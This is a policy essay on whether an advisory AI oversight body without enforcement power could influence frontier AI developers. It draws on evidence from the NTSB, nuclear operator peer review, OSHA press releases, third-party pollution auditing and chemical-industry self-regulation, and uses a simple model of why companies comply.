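# Could an AI oversight body work without enforcement power? Evidence from aviation, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulation

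## The powers an oversight body can have, and what it means for one to work

Regulators in most dangerous industries can fine a company, withdraw its licence or shut it down. Many of these industries also have oversight bodies without these powers. They include accident investigators, confidential reporting schemes, committees of outside experts and inspection programmes that operators run for one another. These bodies gather information and report on it, but others decide whether to act. The best known is probably the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It cannot fine an airline or order a manufacturer to change a part, but aircraft and trains carry equipment it recommended.

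Here, an advisory body is an oversight body whose conclusions nobody is legally required to follow. In the autumn of 2026 it became a practical question whether such a body could usefully oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The National Law Review pointed out that the accord carries no penalties and names no federal agency to check compliance. Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed investigative boards. A House bill of 18 November would create one with no regulatory or enforcement authority, according to Infosecurity Magazine's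 *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Senator Edward Markey's version would also be non-regulatory but could subpoena evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

Many people think this is not enough. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Their letter combines two complaints, that outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing and that the companies need not change anything when outsiders object. A board with only subpoena power would partly address the first complaint but not the second, so it matters which one a given proposal is supposed to fix. After the midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers, *November 2026 US Tech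 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the shape of any AI effort in Congress was still unclear.

### Eight powers

Enforcement power means legal authority to impose a consequence for disobedience, such as a fine, a licence refusal or a shutdown order. In ordinary talk "enforcement" covers a good deal more than that, and people who say that a body has "no teeth" may mean that it cannot punish, that it cannot get hold of documents, or merely that companies ignore it. Separating the powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, gives this list:

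1. Receiving voluntary information. A pilot, an engineer or a company chooses to hand something over, and the body works with whatever arrives. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, mostly come in this way.
2. Compelling information. The body has compulsory access: legal authority to demand documents, testimony or entry to a site.
3. Publishing. The body can put its findings before the public without the company's consent.
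4. Recommending. A recommendation is a formal, recorded request that a named recipient take a stated action. It goes further than publishing because it fixes who should do what, and so who has failed to do it.
5. Requiring a response. A duty to respond obliges the recipient to answer a recommendation, with reasons, but not to accept it.
6. Setting standards. The body writes down what safe practice consists of. Unless somebody can hold companies to the standard, it remains advice, only in more detail.
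7. Licensing. The body decides who may operate, or which product may go on sale. Licences can also attach to the inspectors: under the Frontier Act, a House bill, a new Commerce Department official could license the organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
8. Penalising or stopping. The body can fine a company or order it to cease. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department this power over the largest AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

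Only the powers to license and to penalise or stop count as enforcement power over safety. The list is only roughly ordered, and a body can have a later power without having all the earlier ones. A private association can publish whatever it likes about a product without being able to demand documents from the maker. An inspectorate can have full access to a site but be required to keep what it saw there confidential.

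The NTSB has an unusual set of powers, which carry legal force but only for finding out what happened in an accident. The U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations* section requires it to investigate every accident involving civil aircraft, so neither the airline nor the Board can block an investigation because it would be awkward. The Code's *Administrative* section lets the Board hold hearings, administer oaths and subpoena witnesses and evidence. A witness who ignores a subpoena can end up before a federal judge.

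Once the Board has established what happened, it has little legal power. It can recommend a new rule to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of airlines and aircraft. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary 90 days to reply in writing, either adopting the recommendation in full, adopting part of it, or refusing it. The Secretary must give a timetable for whatever is adopted and detailed reasons for whatever is refused. The Board then publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free public database, and every year the Secretary must report to Congress on the recommendations about airline operations that the department has refused or not yet finished carrying out. After that, the Board can only ask again, and the Secretary may keep refusing indefinitely as long as the refusal is on the record.

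This duty to respond is narrower than it looks. It falls on the Secretary and, under the U.S. Code's *Responses to safety recommendations* section, on the head of the Coast Guard. The same clauses place no such duty on an airline or an aircraft manufacturer, although the Board sends recommendations to companies too. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for AI would have to decide whether the duty should reach the developers themselves, which would go beyond what these clauses do. (The NTSB has one more power that fits badly into any list: its judges hear appeals from pilots and mechanics whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. That lets it undo another agency's penalty, not impose one of its own.)

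The label given to a power can also be misleading. Under a House bill on AI and national security, the National Security Agency would examine new models before release and make "recommendations". According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer could then generally deploy the model only after implementing them. That is licensing by the definitions above. By contrast, an executive order of June 2026 provides for developers to let the government see a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and it expressly authorises no licensing or preclearance.

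### Who stands behind the advice

"Without enforcement power" can describe a single body or the whole system around it, and the difference greatly affects how far the evidence applies to AI. The NTSB cannot order a safety change, but the FAA can, and the NTSB often sends its advice straight to the FAA. An airline that reads an NTSB report knows that a binding rule may follow. The U.S. Code also lets other agencies investigate the same accident under their own powers. An outside sanction is a burden or penalty that someone other than the oversight body imposes. It can come from regulators, insurers, customers, courts or legislatures.

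So a good record for the NTSB would show that an advisory body can work alongside a regulator, but it would be much weaker evidence that one can work without a regulator. The United States had no federal counterpart to the FAA for frontier AI at the end of 2026, and the accord did not create one. The most relevant precedents may therefore be those in which the law added little to the body's influence, even where they are older or less clear-cut than the aviation record.

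Most of the evidence comes from the bodies below. Two of them rely on peer review, in which one operator is inspected by experts from other operators.

| Body | Sector | Founded | Powers held | Powers lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | Aviation and other transport | 1967 | Compel information, publish, recommend, require a response from some officials | Set standards, license operators, penalise or stop |
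| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US, run by NASA) | Aviation | 1976 | Receive voluntary reports, publish them without names | Compel information, require a response, license, penalise |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US) | Nuclear power | 1979 | Peer review by agreement, set industry standards, recommend | Compel information by law, license, fine or shut down |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Nuclear power | 1989 | Peer review by agreement, recommend | Compel information by law, license, fine or shut down |
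| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear materials and safety | 1957 | Inspect under agreements with states, report breaches, issue safety standards | License, fine or shut down a state's facilities |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (US) | Nuclear power | 1957 | Review reactor licence applications, publish, recommend | Grant or refuse the licence |
| Food and Drug Administration advisory committees (US) | Medicines | 1972 (the law that governs them) | Review evidence, vote on advice, usually in public | Approve or refuse a medicine |
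| Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry (American Medical Association) | Medicines | 1905 | Set its own rules for acceptance, test products, publish verdicts | Compel information, ban a product, fine a maker |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | AI | 2023 | Test models that developers share, publish | Compel access, license, penalise or stop |

None of these bodies can close a plant or keep a product off the market. They differ most in how they get information. The NTSB can demand it and the International Atomic Energy Agency has rights of entry that states grant by agreement, while most of the others depend on cooperation. They also differ in how much they make public. The two associations of nuclear operators keep their reports on individual plants largely private, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that an advisory body can exert pressure only through public embarrassment.

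### Three tests of whether a body works

People who say an advisory body "works" may mean that it learns the truth about the danger, that the people it advises follow its recommendations, or that fewer people are harmed as a result. Success at one does not guarantee success at another, and there is most evidence about the first and least about the third.

To learn the truth, an oversight body needs more than legal access, because a subpoena helps only if its investigators know what to ask for. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, the NTSB relied on Boeing's expertise. It emerged only later that the company had not handed over a study of fuel-tank vapours in military 747s. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk settings, says that auditors need independence, resources and competence as well as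 access. It adds that an auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, since it wants to be hired again. This is directly relevant to independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models or examine developers' safety practices. The White House accord asks each company to work with one, and the National Law Review noted that it sets no rules for who qualifies.

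There is no precise way to score this test, because nobody can count the facts a body missed. The best available check is to compare its findings with what later emerged from other sources, such as a lawsuit, a whistleblower or another accident.

Whether people follow the advice is easier to count, so the count attracts more trust than it deserves. The Secretary of Transportation's 90-day reply to an NTSB recommendation records only what the Secretary intends to do. A promise may take years to carry out, and a partial acceptance may leave out the part that mattered. A body can raise its adoption rate by asking for little, or for what the company had already planned. The rate can also understate a body's influence. If a plant manager repairs a fault the week before the inspectors arrive, there is no recommendation to count, even though the inspection caused the repair. An adoption rate is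 therefore useful only alongside an account of how demanding the advice was and what the recipient would have done anyway.

The third test, whether harm fell because of the body, matters most and is the hardest to pass convincingly. It requires knowing what would have happened without the body, and safety in these industries has had many other causes. While accident investigators were making recommendations over the decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, better simulators and better weather forecasts, and regulators wrote rules of their own. Legislatures and industries also tend to found oversight bodies after a disaster or a run of accidents. After such an unusually bad period, some improvement would follow by chance alone, and the same disaster will usually have prompted other reforms in the same years.

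It is even harder to tell whether an oversight body works when the disasters it is meant to prevent are rare. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe happens once every ten years on average, and each one is independent of the last. If nothing changes, the chance of ten years without one is e⁻¹, or about 37%. If a new oversight body halves the risk, the chance is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%. Ten quiet years are only about 1.6 times as likely under a body that halved the risk as under one that did nothing, so they are weak evidence on which to base a policy. If the risk stayed at its old level, the chance of having no catastrophe would fall to 5% only over a period of about thirty years.

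Smaller events happen often enough to count, which is one reason to collect reports of near misses. But the count can rise while the danger falls, because people report more incidents when they come to trust a reporting scheme.

Researchers mostly avoid the problem of measuring whether oversight works. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in industries with severe, uncertain risks and a few dominant firms. They say they did not measure how well any of the nine regimes works or establish cause and effect. They assume that oversight is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the conditions of the industry. That may well be right, but their comparison does not show that the regimes made anyone safer.

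Evidence that a recommendation reduced harm is better when there are few steps between the recommendation and its effect. The NTSB pressed for devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. This recommendation concerned one piece of equipment and one kind of accident, so an analyst can check when airlines fitted the devices and whether that kind of accident then became rarer while others did not. But the FAA made the equipment compulsory, so some of the credit belongs to its rule. It is much harder to trace the effects of advice about how a company manages itself or how freely its engineers can raise doubts, and much of an AI oversight body's advice would probably be of that sort.

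## Why a company might follow advice it is free to refuse

A company may follow an advisory body's recommendation because the change is worth making for its own sake, or because it fears what customers, courts or a regulator would do if it refused. A simple model helps to separate these reasons. Its numbers are hypothetical and only show how the parts of the model fit together.

### A model of the decision

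The company follows the recommendation when

C < A + d(R + K + S)

C is the full cost of the change, including delay and lost sales. A is the company's own benefit from the change, such as fewer breakdowns, which it gets whether or not anyone is watching. The letter d is the chance, between 0 and 1, that a refusal becomes known. R is the reputation the company would then lose, and K is what customers, insurers or courts would make it pay (insurers have put real pressure on nuclear operators). S is the expected cost of action by a regulator or legislature, so it already allows for the chance that neither acts.

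If C = 10, A = 3, R = 4, K = 6, S = 10 and a refusal has a 50% chance of becoming known, the right-hand side is 3 + 0.5 × (4 + 6 + 10) = 13. This is greater than C, so the company complies. The table shows what happens when some of the figures change.

| Case | C | d | S | A + d(R + K + S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 13 | Complies |
| Refusals rarely become known | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Refuses |
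| No regulator or legislature would act | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | Refuses |
| Expensive change | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 13 | Refuses |
| Expensive change, refusal certain to become known | 50 | 1 | 10 | 23 | Refuses |

With a regulator in the background, the company complies once d passes 0.35. Without one, d has to pass 0.7, so an advisory body that stands alone would have to make refusals twice as visible to get the same result. It might manage this by publishing everything. But when the change costs 50, no amount of publicity is enough at these values, because R, K and S together would have to exceed 47 even if everyone were certain to hear of the refusal. Postponing a major AI model could easily cost this much.

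An advisory body can raise d by publishing its recommendations and the replies. It can raise A, or at least the managers' estimate of A, by explaining a danger they had underrated, and lower C by finding a cheaper fix. It does not directly control K or S and can only inform the people who do.

Two of the model's omissions matter most for catastrophes. First, A includes only the company's own benefit. If an accident would mainly harm strangers, the company may gain little by preventing it, and a court cannot collect more than the company owns. Second, the model treats d as fixed, although a refusal may go unnoticed for years and then become front-page news the day after a disaster. Managers who think the disaster very unlikely can then behave as if d were close to zero.

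### Persuasion backed by penalties

The best-known account of why S matters is Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1995, first published in 1992), which pictures a regulator's options as an enforcement pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains the rule and asks the company to follow it. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and eventually to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020) stresses that the soft approach at the base works as long as the regulator is able and willing to escalate to a severe response, a condition that people tend to forget.

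Braithwaite suggested in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can speak softly when they carry big sticks and a range of smaller ones. The smaller sticks matter because a regulator that can only close a factory will hesitate to do so over a missing guardrail, and the factory's managers know this. He later applied the pyramid to tax collection in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), writing that taxpayers know the authority can use coercion but will generally comply after persuasion and education.

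In the model, a company that complies never pays S, even if S was the reason it complied. A regulator may therefore fine hardly anyone even when the possibility of a fine is the main reason companies comply. An observer who watched only the regulator's daily work would see a lot of friendly conversation and might conclude that conversation was enough to secure compliance.

An advisory body can only persuade, which is the base of the pyramid, so the theory implies that its persuasion will work best when someone else can impose the sanctions higher up. Braithwaite's later work moves in this direction with a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which a weak regulator facing a powerful corporation escalates by bringing in allies. The NTSB's reliance on the FAA is a fairly simple example.

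*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* concludes that the "benign big gun", the idea that a severe threat held in reserve makes persuasion easier, fails as a general theory of regulation. It cites evidence that nonviolent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that adding a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective. Fines on companies are very different from armed struggle, so this evidence does little to weaken the pyramid in its original setting, business regulation. But it does show that a heavier threat does not always make persuasion easier, and that the claim needs testing on companies.

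### Inspections and promises without penalties

Workplace safety provides the most direct tests, because governments inspect many similar workplaces and injuries are common enough to count. The cleanest test comes from California, where the safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The injury data came from the workers' compensation system (HealthDay, *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*). Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, with no discernible damage to sales, credit ratings or survival.

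Random selection makes this unusually good evidence that inspection itself reduced injuries, because it rules out the possibility that inspectors went to firms that were about to improve. But the study compared inspection with no inspection, and California's inspectors can impose fines. It therefore cannot show how much of the 9% reduction came from advice and how much from fear of a penalty, which the designer of an advisory body needs to know. It also provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. A sample of 818 workplaces can reveal a change in cuts, falls and strained backs, but an explosion that kills dozens of people might not happen at any of them in a generation.

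*A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) compares inspections that lead to penalties with inspections that don't. It covers 43 studies from 1990 to 2013, selected from 11,947 search results. The review found strong evidence that inspections with citations and penalties reduce injuries, according to the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research institute. It found weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

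This appears to weaken the case for advisory bodies, but that depends on what the review counted as a penalty. According to OHS Canada, a trade magazine, the review classed an inspector's order to fix something as a penalty, and it found that orders alone made workplaces safer. An order need not carry a fine, but the employer has a legal duty to obey it. The review therefore suggests that a binding instruction can work without a fine. It leaves open whether a formal recommendation, which differs from an order only in that the recipient may refuse it, would have some of the same effect.

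Another review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, reached much less certain conclusions. It found that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the size of the reduction is uncertain. It also found the effect of fines uncertain, and rated the evidence as low to very low in quality. The two reviews differ partly because they graded studies with different strictness. It seems reasonable to believe that penalties help, but there is little evidence of how much. Neither review can show whether penalties help prevent catastrophes, because pooling 43 studies of everyday injuries makes the estimate more precise only for those injuries.

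The chemical industry has regulated itself with practically no sanctions. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry sank. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it had never done so and did not require outside checks.

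It was reasonable to think the programme might work anyway. Executives would be embarrassed to report poor progress to one another at meetings. Firms could learn cheaper ways to cut waste, which in the model would lower C or raise A. The codes might also change what managers thought a responsible company should do, which the model handles badly because it treats a company's preferences as fixed.

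King and Lenox tested this on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. From 1990 onwards, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on the study's standardised scale, or about a tenth of the standard deviation of firms' annual changes. When the analysis relied on changes within each firm, the estimates were still negative but not statistically significant. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

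Meanwhile the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so an association that counted only its members' progress could have reported impressive results. Comparing members with non-members changes that conclusion, because non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace.

Dirtier firms were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, since a firm with a bad record could point to it after an accident as evidence of good faith. If so, a voluntary scheme can reduce R for the firms that most need the pressure. Giving AI companies public credit for signing up to a code before anybody has checked what they do risks the same effect.

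The study has two weaknesses. Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data do not capture; perhaps they reported their emissions more carefully. And although Responsible Care was a response to Bhopal, King and Lenox measured routine pollution because, they explain, accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. A member could have made its plant much less likely to explode without changing its yearly emissions, and the study would have recorded no improvement.

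They contrast the programme with the nuclear operators' inspection scheme, which was backed by a federal regulator. King later explained in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that industry programmes that work tend to rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance. In the model, these programmes need a substantial S or R from outside and a d that the members do not control.

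### Making bad conduct visible

Publicity is the obvious tool for a body that cannot punish. The most striking evidence that it works comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a set amount, $40,000 in most regions. It did not publish the threshold, so employers had no particular reason to end up just below it. This allowed Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, to compare what happened after penalties just above and just below the threshold.

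Johnson looked mainly at neighbouring workplaces in the same sector, whose managers might have read about the case in a local newspaper. A press release reduced violations at workplaces within five kilometres by 73%. The reduction was about 36% within ten kilometres and around 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Johnson's 2017 draft also reports fewer inspections prompted by a death or another very serious accident. For comparison, the draft cites earlier research in which an OSHA inspection cut later violations at the inspected site by 28% to 48%.

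These effects are very large for a page of text and should be treated with some caution. Crossing the threshold made a press release more likely but did not guarantee one, so the 73% is an estimate of a release's effect, scaled up from a smaller difference. The online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* reports a raw difference of about 0.4 violations per inspection, with a standard error of 0.25, against an average of 2.29. That is an imprecise estimate of a drop of about a fifth. The headline comparison also changed from at least 40 extra OSHA inspections to match one press release in the draft to 210 in the published article. Publicity probably did improve compliance, but the number of inspections a release can replace is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

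The study has limited bearing on advisory bodies because every company in the comparison had already received a penalty of roughly $40,000. Johnson measured what publicity added to a fine, so the result does not show that publicity can replace one. A manager who read the press release learned that a competitor had been embarrassed, but also that OSHA was in the area and issuing large penalties. Johnson discusses both as possible explanations for the result. In the model, such a press release can raise a company's estimate of S as well as d.

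One finding suggests that fear of OSHA was not the only reason workplaces improved. In the draft, workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions and showed no improvement where unions were weak. Employers everywhere faced the same regulator, but only some had workers who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Those demands belong with K, the costs imposed by anyone other than the regulator. Johnson (2022) later also reported larger effects in places with robust local newspapers. Publicity needs an audience that can act on it, so a report on AI safety that interests only specialists might have little effect.

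Johnson's evidence includes inspections after deaths, so it is more relevant to severe harm than a count of minor injuries would be. But these accidents happened at single workplaces and were numerous enough to compare statistically. OSHA was also publicising breaches of existing rules. When an advisory body warns of a disaster that has never happened, the company can answer that it has broken no rule and that the danger is speculative. The study doesn't show whether publicity would work against that answer.

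Publicity also depends on somebody finding out the truth. The best evidence on how lenient auditors are with companies they rely on for work comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

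The old system was close to useless. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent teams that measured particulates at the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors often reported figures just under the limit, and many charged less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, in which each plant got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, and independent engineers repeated a randomly chosen 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'. False reports that a plant was within the limit fell by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement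 did not come from recruiting better people.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, although they argue that the extreme readings were genuine. The reductions came entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

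The way the regulator responded to violations offers a good explanation. Among plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity. Among plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was above 70%. Better auditing made every plant's pollution more visible, but only the worst plants faced much risk of a severe penalty. This pattern is about as close as real data come to the product of d and S in the model. It also implies that honest auditors would have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on their findings.

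For AI, the most useful and cheapest part may be having someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluator, and having a second team repeat some of the work. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so its results don't show which mattered most or whether an evaluator would stay honest with only one or two in place. The results also cover only two years, and auditors and engineers might learn to collude over a longer period.

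The analogy is weakest for rare catastrophes. An engineer can take a reading from the same chimney ten days after the auditor and compare the two. A second AI evaluator could likewise rerun tests and catch a false report of the results. But if neither evaluator had thought to test for the failure that eventually caused a disaster, their results would agree and the check would miss it.

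## Investigating aviation accidents and recommending changes

Accident investigators study a failure that has already happened, so they don't have to guess which failure to test for. They find out why it happened and then try to persuade others to prevent a repeat. The NTSB has done this since 1967. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), by the end of 2025 it had investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents and issued more than 15,700 recommendations across all kinds of transport. Its work has produced one of the longest public records of an advisory body's recommendations and what came of them.

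### From the wreckage to the recommendation

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and all 177 people on board survived.

The Board must investigate every civil aircraft accident, so nobody had to decide whether such a lucky escape deserved an investigation. It also writes the rules on who must notify it. Its investigators can enter the site and inspect any related record, and the U.S. Code requires the aircraft and its parts to be preserved until the Board's regulations allow them to be moved. Only the Board may decide how to test a part, who runs the test and who watches. Without that clause, a manufacturer might run the crucial test on its own product. Since 2024 the Board has also been able to demand design data from manufacturers,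 their suppliers and their parent companies so that it can run its own simulations.

Some of these duties carry penalties. Under the U.S. Code, someone who breaks the rules on preserving an aircraft is liable for up to $1,000 a day, a small sum for an airline, but someone who knowingly hides part of the wreckage can go to prison for ten years. These penalties protect the investigation and do not apply to a company that ignores the resulting advice. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains that the police or the FBI take the lead if the evidence points to a deliberate crime.

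The Board has only about 400 employees to cover aircraft, ships, trains, roads and pipelines, so it uses a "party system" to bring in outside organisations that can supply technical knowledge. The FAA takes part by law and the Board chooses the other parties, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. In an aviation case, these usually include the airline, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, and the makers of the airframe and engines. Their specialists join working groups, each led by a Board investigator. The parties help gather facts and may propose findings, but the Board does its own analysis.

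Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers cannot serve as party representatives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Board can suspend or expel a party that withholds information. Expulsion is a more serious threat than the $1,000 fine because the company would lose its early view of the evidence about an accident that may cost it a lot of money.

In the Alaska Airlines case, investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the panel during manufacturing without making the record that Boeing's procedure required. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records it would rather keep private, but only if its staff made them. The investigators also had no audio from the cockpit voice recorder.

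The Board then determines the probable cause, in major cases by a vote of its members at a public meeting. The Secretary of Transportation may take part in an investigation but not in this decision. In this case the Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and listed the FAA's ineffective inspections as a contributing cause. Until 1974 the Board was part of the Transportation Department, so it would have been criticising another agency in its own department. Congress made the Board independent that year on the grounds that no agency could investigate properly unless it was independent of all others. A president can still put pressure on the Board by removing its members.

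The Board published its report on 24 June 2025, nearly 18 months after the accident. It made 19 new recommendations to the FAA and Boeing and repeated five old ones. The Transportation Department then had 90 days to respond in writing to those addressed to it.

The Board grades each response to a recommendation, using categories defined in NTSB's *Status Explanation*. A recommendation stays open after a reply, with the latest response marked acceptable or unacceptable, until the recipient completes the work or the Board stops pursuing it. "Closed—Unacceptable Action" usually means that the recipient disagrees and the Board has no more evidence to offer and sees no point in writing again. There is a separate grade for recipients that never reply.

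Companies sometimes follow recommendations even when no law requires them to respond. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. A small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controls the aircraft's pitch. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, later told mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repaired or dismantled the mechanism, warned operators about unapproved seals and rewrote its assembly instructions. In April 2026 the Board closed all three recommendations as satisfied, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The changes were cheap, and the Board had also written to the US and Canadian regulators, so the case fits the model in which companies follow advice that costs little and a regulator could step in. It doesn't tell us much about what a company would do if the advice were expensive to follow.

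### Keeping the conclusions out of damages suits

A company might be less forthcoming if the investigators' findings could later decide a lawsuit against it. Under the U.S. Code, no part of a Board report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. A federal court in Washington state applied this rule in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, throwing out a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

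The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) applies the bar only to the report that contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and treats the investigators' factual report separately. Victims' lawyers can therefore use much of the factual material, but they have to prove the cause again with their own experts.

In the model from the previous section, the bar slightly reduces K, the cost that courts can impose, in the hope of better information. That is probably a good trade for the Board, which can send its findings to a regulator. An AI oversight body with no regulator to send its findings to would give up more, because the courts might be its main outside sanction. Separately, the Board may publish a trade secret when necessary to protect health and safety, provided it first gives the people concerned notice and a chance to comment.

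### What the acceptance rates count

The Board's best-known statistic is that recipients carry out about four-fifths of its recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* lists an acceptance rate for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate was 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, and it never changed by more than 0.4 percentage points between consecutive years.

These figures vary suspiciously little from year to year. The table gives no numerators or denominators, but the most likely explanation is that each figure covers the Board's whole history up to that year. One bad year would barely change such a cumulative rate. For example, if the Board had closed 10,000 recommendations with 82% accepted, and recipients then accepted only half of 200 more the next year, the rate would fall only to 81.4%.

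The modern figure is also 82%, but it covers only the more than 13,000 recommendations that the Board has closed. If the Board counts closed and issued recommendations in the same way, recipients have carried out roughly 10,700 of the 15,700 it has issued, or about 68%. Many of the rest are still open, and recipients may still carry them out. Another widely quoted figure is that recipients had adopted 73% in whole or in part by 2014. It appears to be a share of all issued recommendations, which would explain why it is lower than 82%.

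The NTSB's published figures for 2025 differ between sources. Its website lists 67 recommendations closed as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, while its annual report to Congress lists 113 and 12. Both sources count a closure once for each recipient, so that rule doesn't explain the gap. The success rates are close (88% and 90%), but the totals for recommendations carried out differ by 46.

Aviation did much worse than the average. The annual report lists 17 aviation recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 8 as unacceptable, a success rate of 68%. Twenty-five closures in one year are too few to establish a trend, but they show that an average across ships, trains and aircraft can hide a weaker record in one of them.

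Featherston, Sterman and colleagues examined the FAA's record in *Up in the Air*, an investigation by the television news team InvestigateTV with the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University. Of the 1,752 aviation recommendations the Board had issued since 2000, 1,396 went to the FAA. Nearly 25% of those had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a newer recommendation after a later crash. Another 187 were still open, and the Board considered the FAA's response unacceptable in about a third of them. Fifteen of these had been outstanding for more than ten years.

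| Measure | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, 2008 | Not stated, probably a running total | 82.2% |
| Adopted in whole or part by 2014 | Apparently all issued | 73% |
| Carried out by the end of 2025 | More than 13,000 closed, all transport | 82% |
| Closed as acceptable in 2025, website | 76 closures, all transport | 88% |
| Closed as acceptable in 2025, annual report | 125 closures, all transport | 90% |
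| Closed as acceptable in 2025, annual report | 25 closures, aviation only | 68% |
| Closed as unacceptable or superseded since 2000 | 1,396 recommendations to the FAA | Nearly 25% |

(The percentages for 2025 come from dividing acceptable closures by acceptable and unacceptable ones together. They leave out other grades, such as recommendations that events had overtaken.)

The figure of nearly 25% differs from the FAA's refusal rate in two ways. It includes recommendations that the Board superseded with better ones containing the necessary parts of the old ones, and the FAA may have been cooperating on those all along. It also leaves out open recommendations that the FAA is resisting. My best reading is that the FAA adopts most of the Board's recommendations but turns down or stalls a substantial minority.

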